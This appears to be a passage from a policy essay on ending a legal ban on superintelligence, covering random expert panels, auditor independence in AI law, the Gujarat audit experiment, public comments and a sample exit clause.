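The table treats each draw as independent. It shows that a small group of opponents can delay the end of a ban, but probably not for long, because the next panel will have different members. When a field is polled with a 90% threshold, the same opponents vote every time, so they could keep delaying the end of the ban.

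Random selection also protects against manufactured agreement. If a company has secured the support of 40% of the experts on the list, the chance that a panel contains 13 of its supporters is about one in 3,600, so the company would still need to persuade some responsive experts.

But repeated draws also give a company more chances to get a favourable panel. Suppose only 60% of the experts on the list think the technology is safe. A single panel will reach 13 votes about 3% of the time. With a new panel every year for 20 years, the chance that at least one lifts the ban is 42%, even if nobody changes their mind. Frequent reviews and random panels are each reasonable, but together they favour whoever wants the ban to end. Requiring a second random panel to confirm the first would cut the 20-year risk to about 1.5%.

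This is a calculation, and there is little direct evidence about how randomly chosen experts would judge a dangerous technology. Courts have long chosen jurors at random, but jurors don't need to understand frontier AI.

### Safeguards in AI law

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The federal government has asked developers to act sooner, and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord that set this deadline is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

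An auditor who depends on a company for work has a reason to please it. Anthropic's draft federal bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Even under that rule, if the company also chooses its evaluator, it could decline to rehire a harsh one the next year.

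An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a better way to pay auditors. Factories there used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) randomly assigned auditors to a group of factories, paid the auditors from a central fund, and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment. It is still some of the best evidence for any safeguard in this area, and legislators writing AI laws could copy the arrangement fairly easily.

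The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that insurers would lose their own money if they misjudged a risk. This could work for cyberattacks but not for human extinction, because nobody would be left to file a claim.

Government evaluators would avoid the problem of developers paying their own auditors. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that government has to do the checking at first because no independent private market for it exists yet. In November 2026, three members of Congress released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would set federal safety requirements for frontier AI (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The discussion draft that followed would place government evaluators inside AI companies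 to test models before the companies use or release them (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Two rival bills would instead rely on independent verification organizations. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

Evaluators inside a company could see unreleased models, which outsiders can't. But they would eat lunch with the people they were judging, and might hope to work there later at several times the salary. This would make the cultural capture that Kwak described more likely. Moving evaluators to a different company every year or two would help, but they would lose some of their detailed knowledge with each move.

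California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks. This makes it harder for a company to hide a bad test result, and it imposes little burden. The law brings out warnings but not reassurance, which is a small drawback because companies rarely need legal protection to report good results. It also can't help if a company avoids running the test.

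A review panel would probably invite public comments too. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 substantive comments sent to US agencies about AI. Businesses were the largest group of commenters. For comments of the same length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone allow information capture.

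This is mildly reassuring, but a citation count is a poor measure of Wagner's problem, because a company can exhaust an agency with long technical claims that cite nothing, or make its case in private meetings. Tran and colleagues also found that trade associations, which often speak for companies, cited legal and government sources much more than individual businesses did. Their results suggest that open comments are worth keeping, because they bring in research that companies leave out.

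### A sample exit clause

A legislature could combine the better-supported safeguards in a clause like this:

1. This Act sets the safety criteria. The regulator may change them only with published reasons, at least a year before a review.
2. A review begins every three years. The panel must publish its decision and reasons within nine months. If it is late, the ban continues and any person may ask a court to order a decision.
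3. An independent office keeps a register of experts who meet the qualifications in this Act. Employees and shareholders of AI developers, and staff of groups that campaign for or against the ban, may testify but may not judge.
4. The office draws 15 experts from the register by lot. They vote in secret, and at least 13 must find that the technology meets the criteria.
5. If they do, the office draws a second panel of 15 different experts, who must reach the same finding by the same majority.
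6. Developers and the government pay equally into a fund for safety tests. The office assigns testers by lot, and the panels must disregard any result that a developer won't let the testers check.
7. The office may license research on systems below the limit in this Act. Licensed researchers must publish all their results, except details that would help someone cause serious harm.
8. If both panels find that the technology meets the criteria, the legislature must vote within 100 days on whether to end the ban.

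The last item keeps the political decision separate from the safety finding, as the EU's 2015 opt-outs did for GM crops. The secret ballot makes it harder to pay for votes, as long as the office announces only whether a panel reached 13.

If 10% of the register are committed opponents and everyone else thinks the technology is safe, both panels will approve it about 67% of the time. The chance of three failed reviews in a row is about 4%. If only 60% of the register think it is safe, both panels will approve it in fewer than 1 in 1,000 reviews. The clause therefore favours keeping the ban, which is reasonable for superintelligence but would be too strict for a new vaccine.

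Its weakest point is the register. A random draw reproduces whatever balance of opinion the register contains, so anyone who can change the register doesn't need to influence the draw. If opponents add 125 committed allies to a register of 1,000 that already includes 100, their share rises from 10% to 20%, and the chance that both panels approve a safe technology falls from 67% to 16%. A company could also add allies, but it would need many more to force an approval. The legislature can write strict qualifications and close the register a year before each draw. But over 10 or 20 years, the companies and donors that pay for training and research will strongly influence who qualifies.
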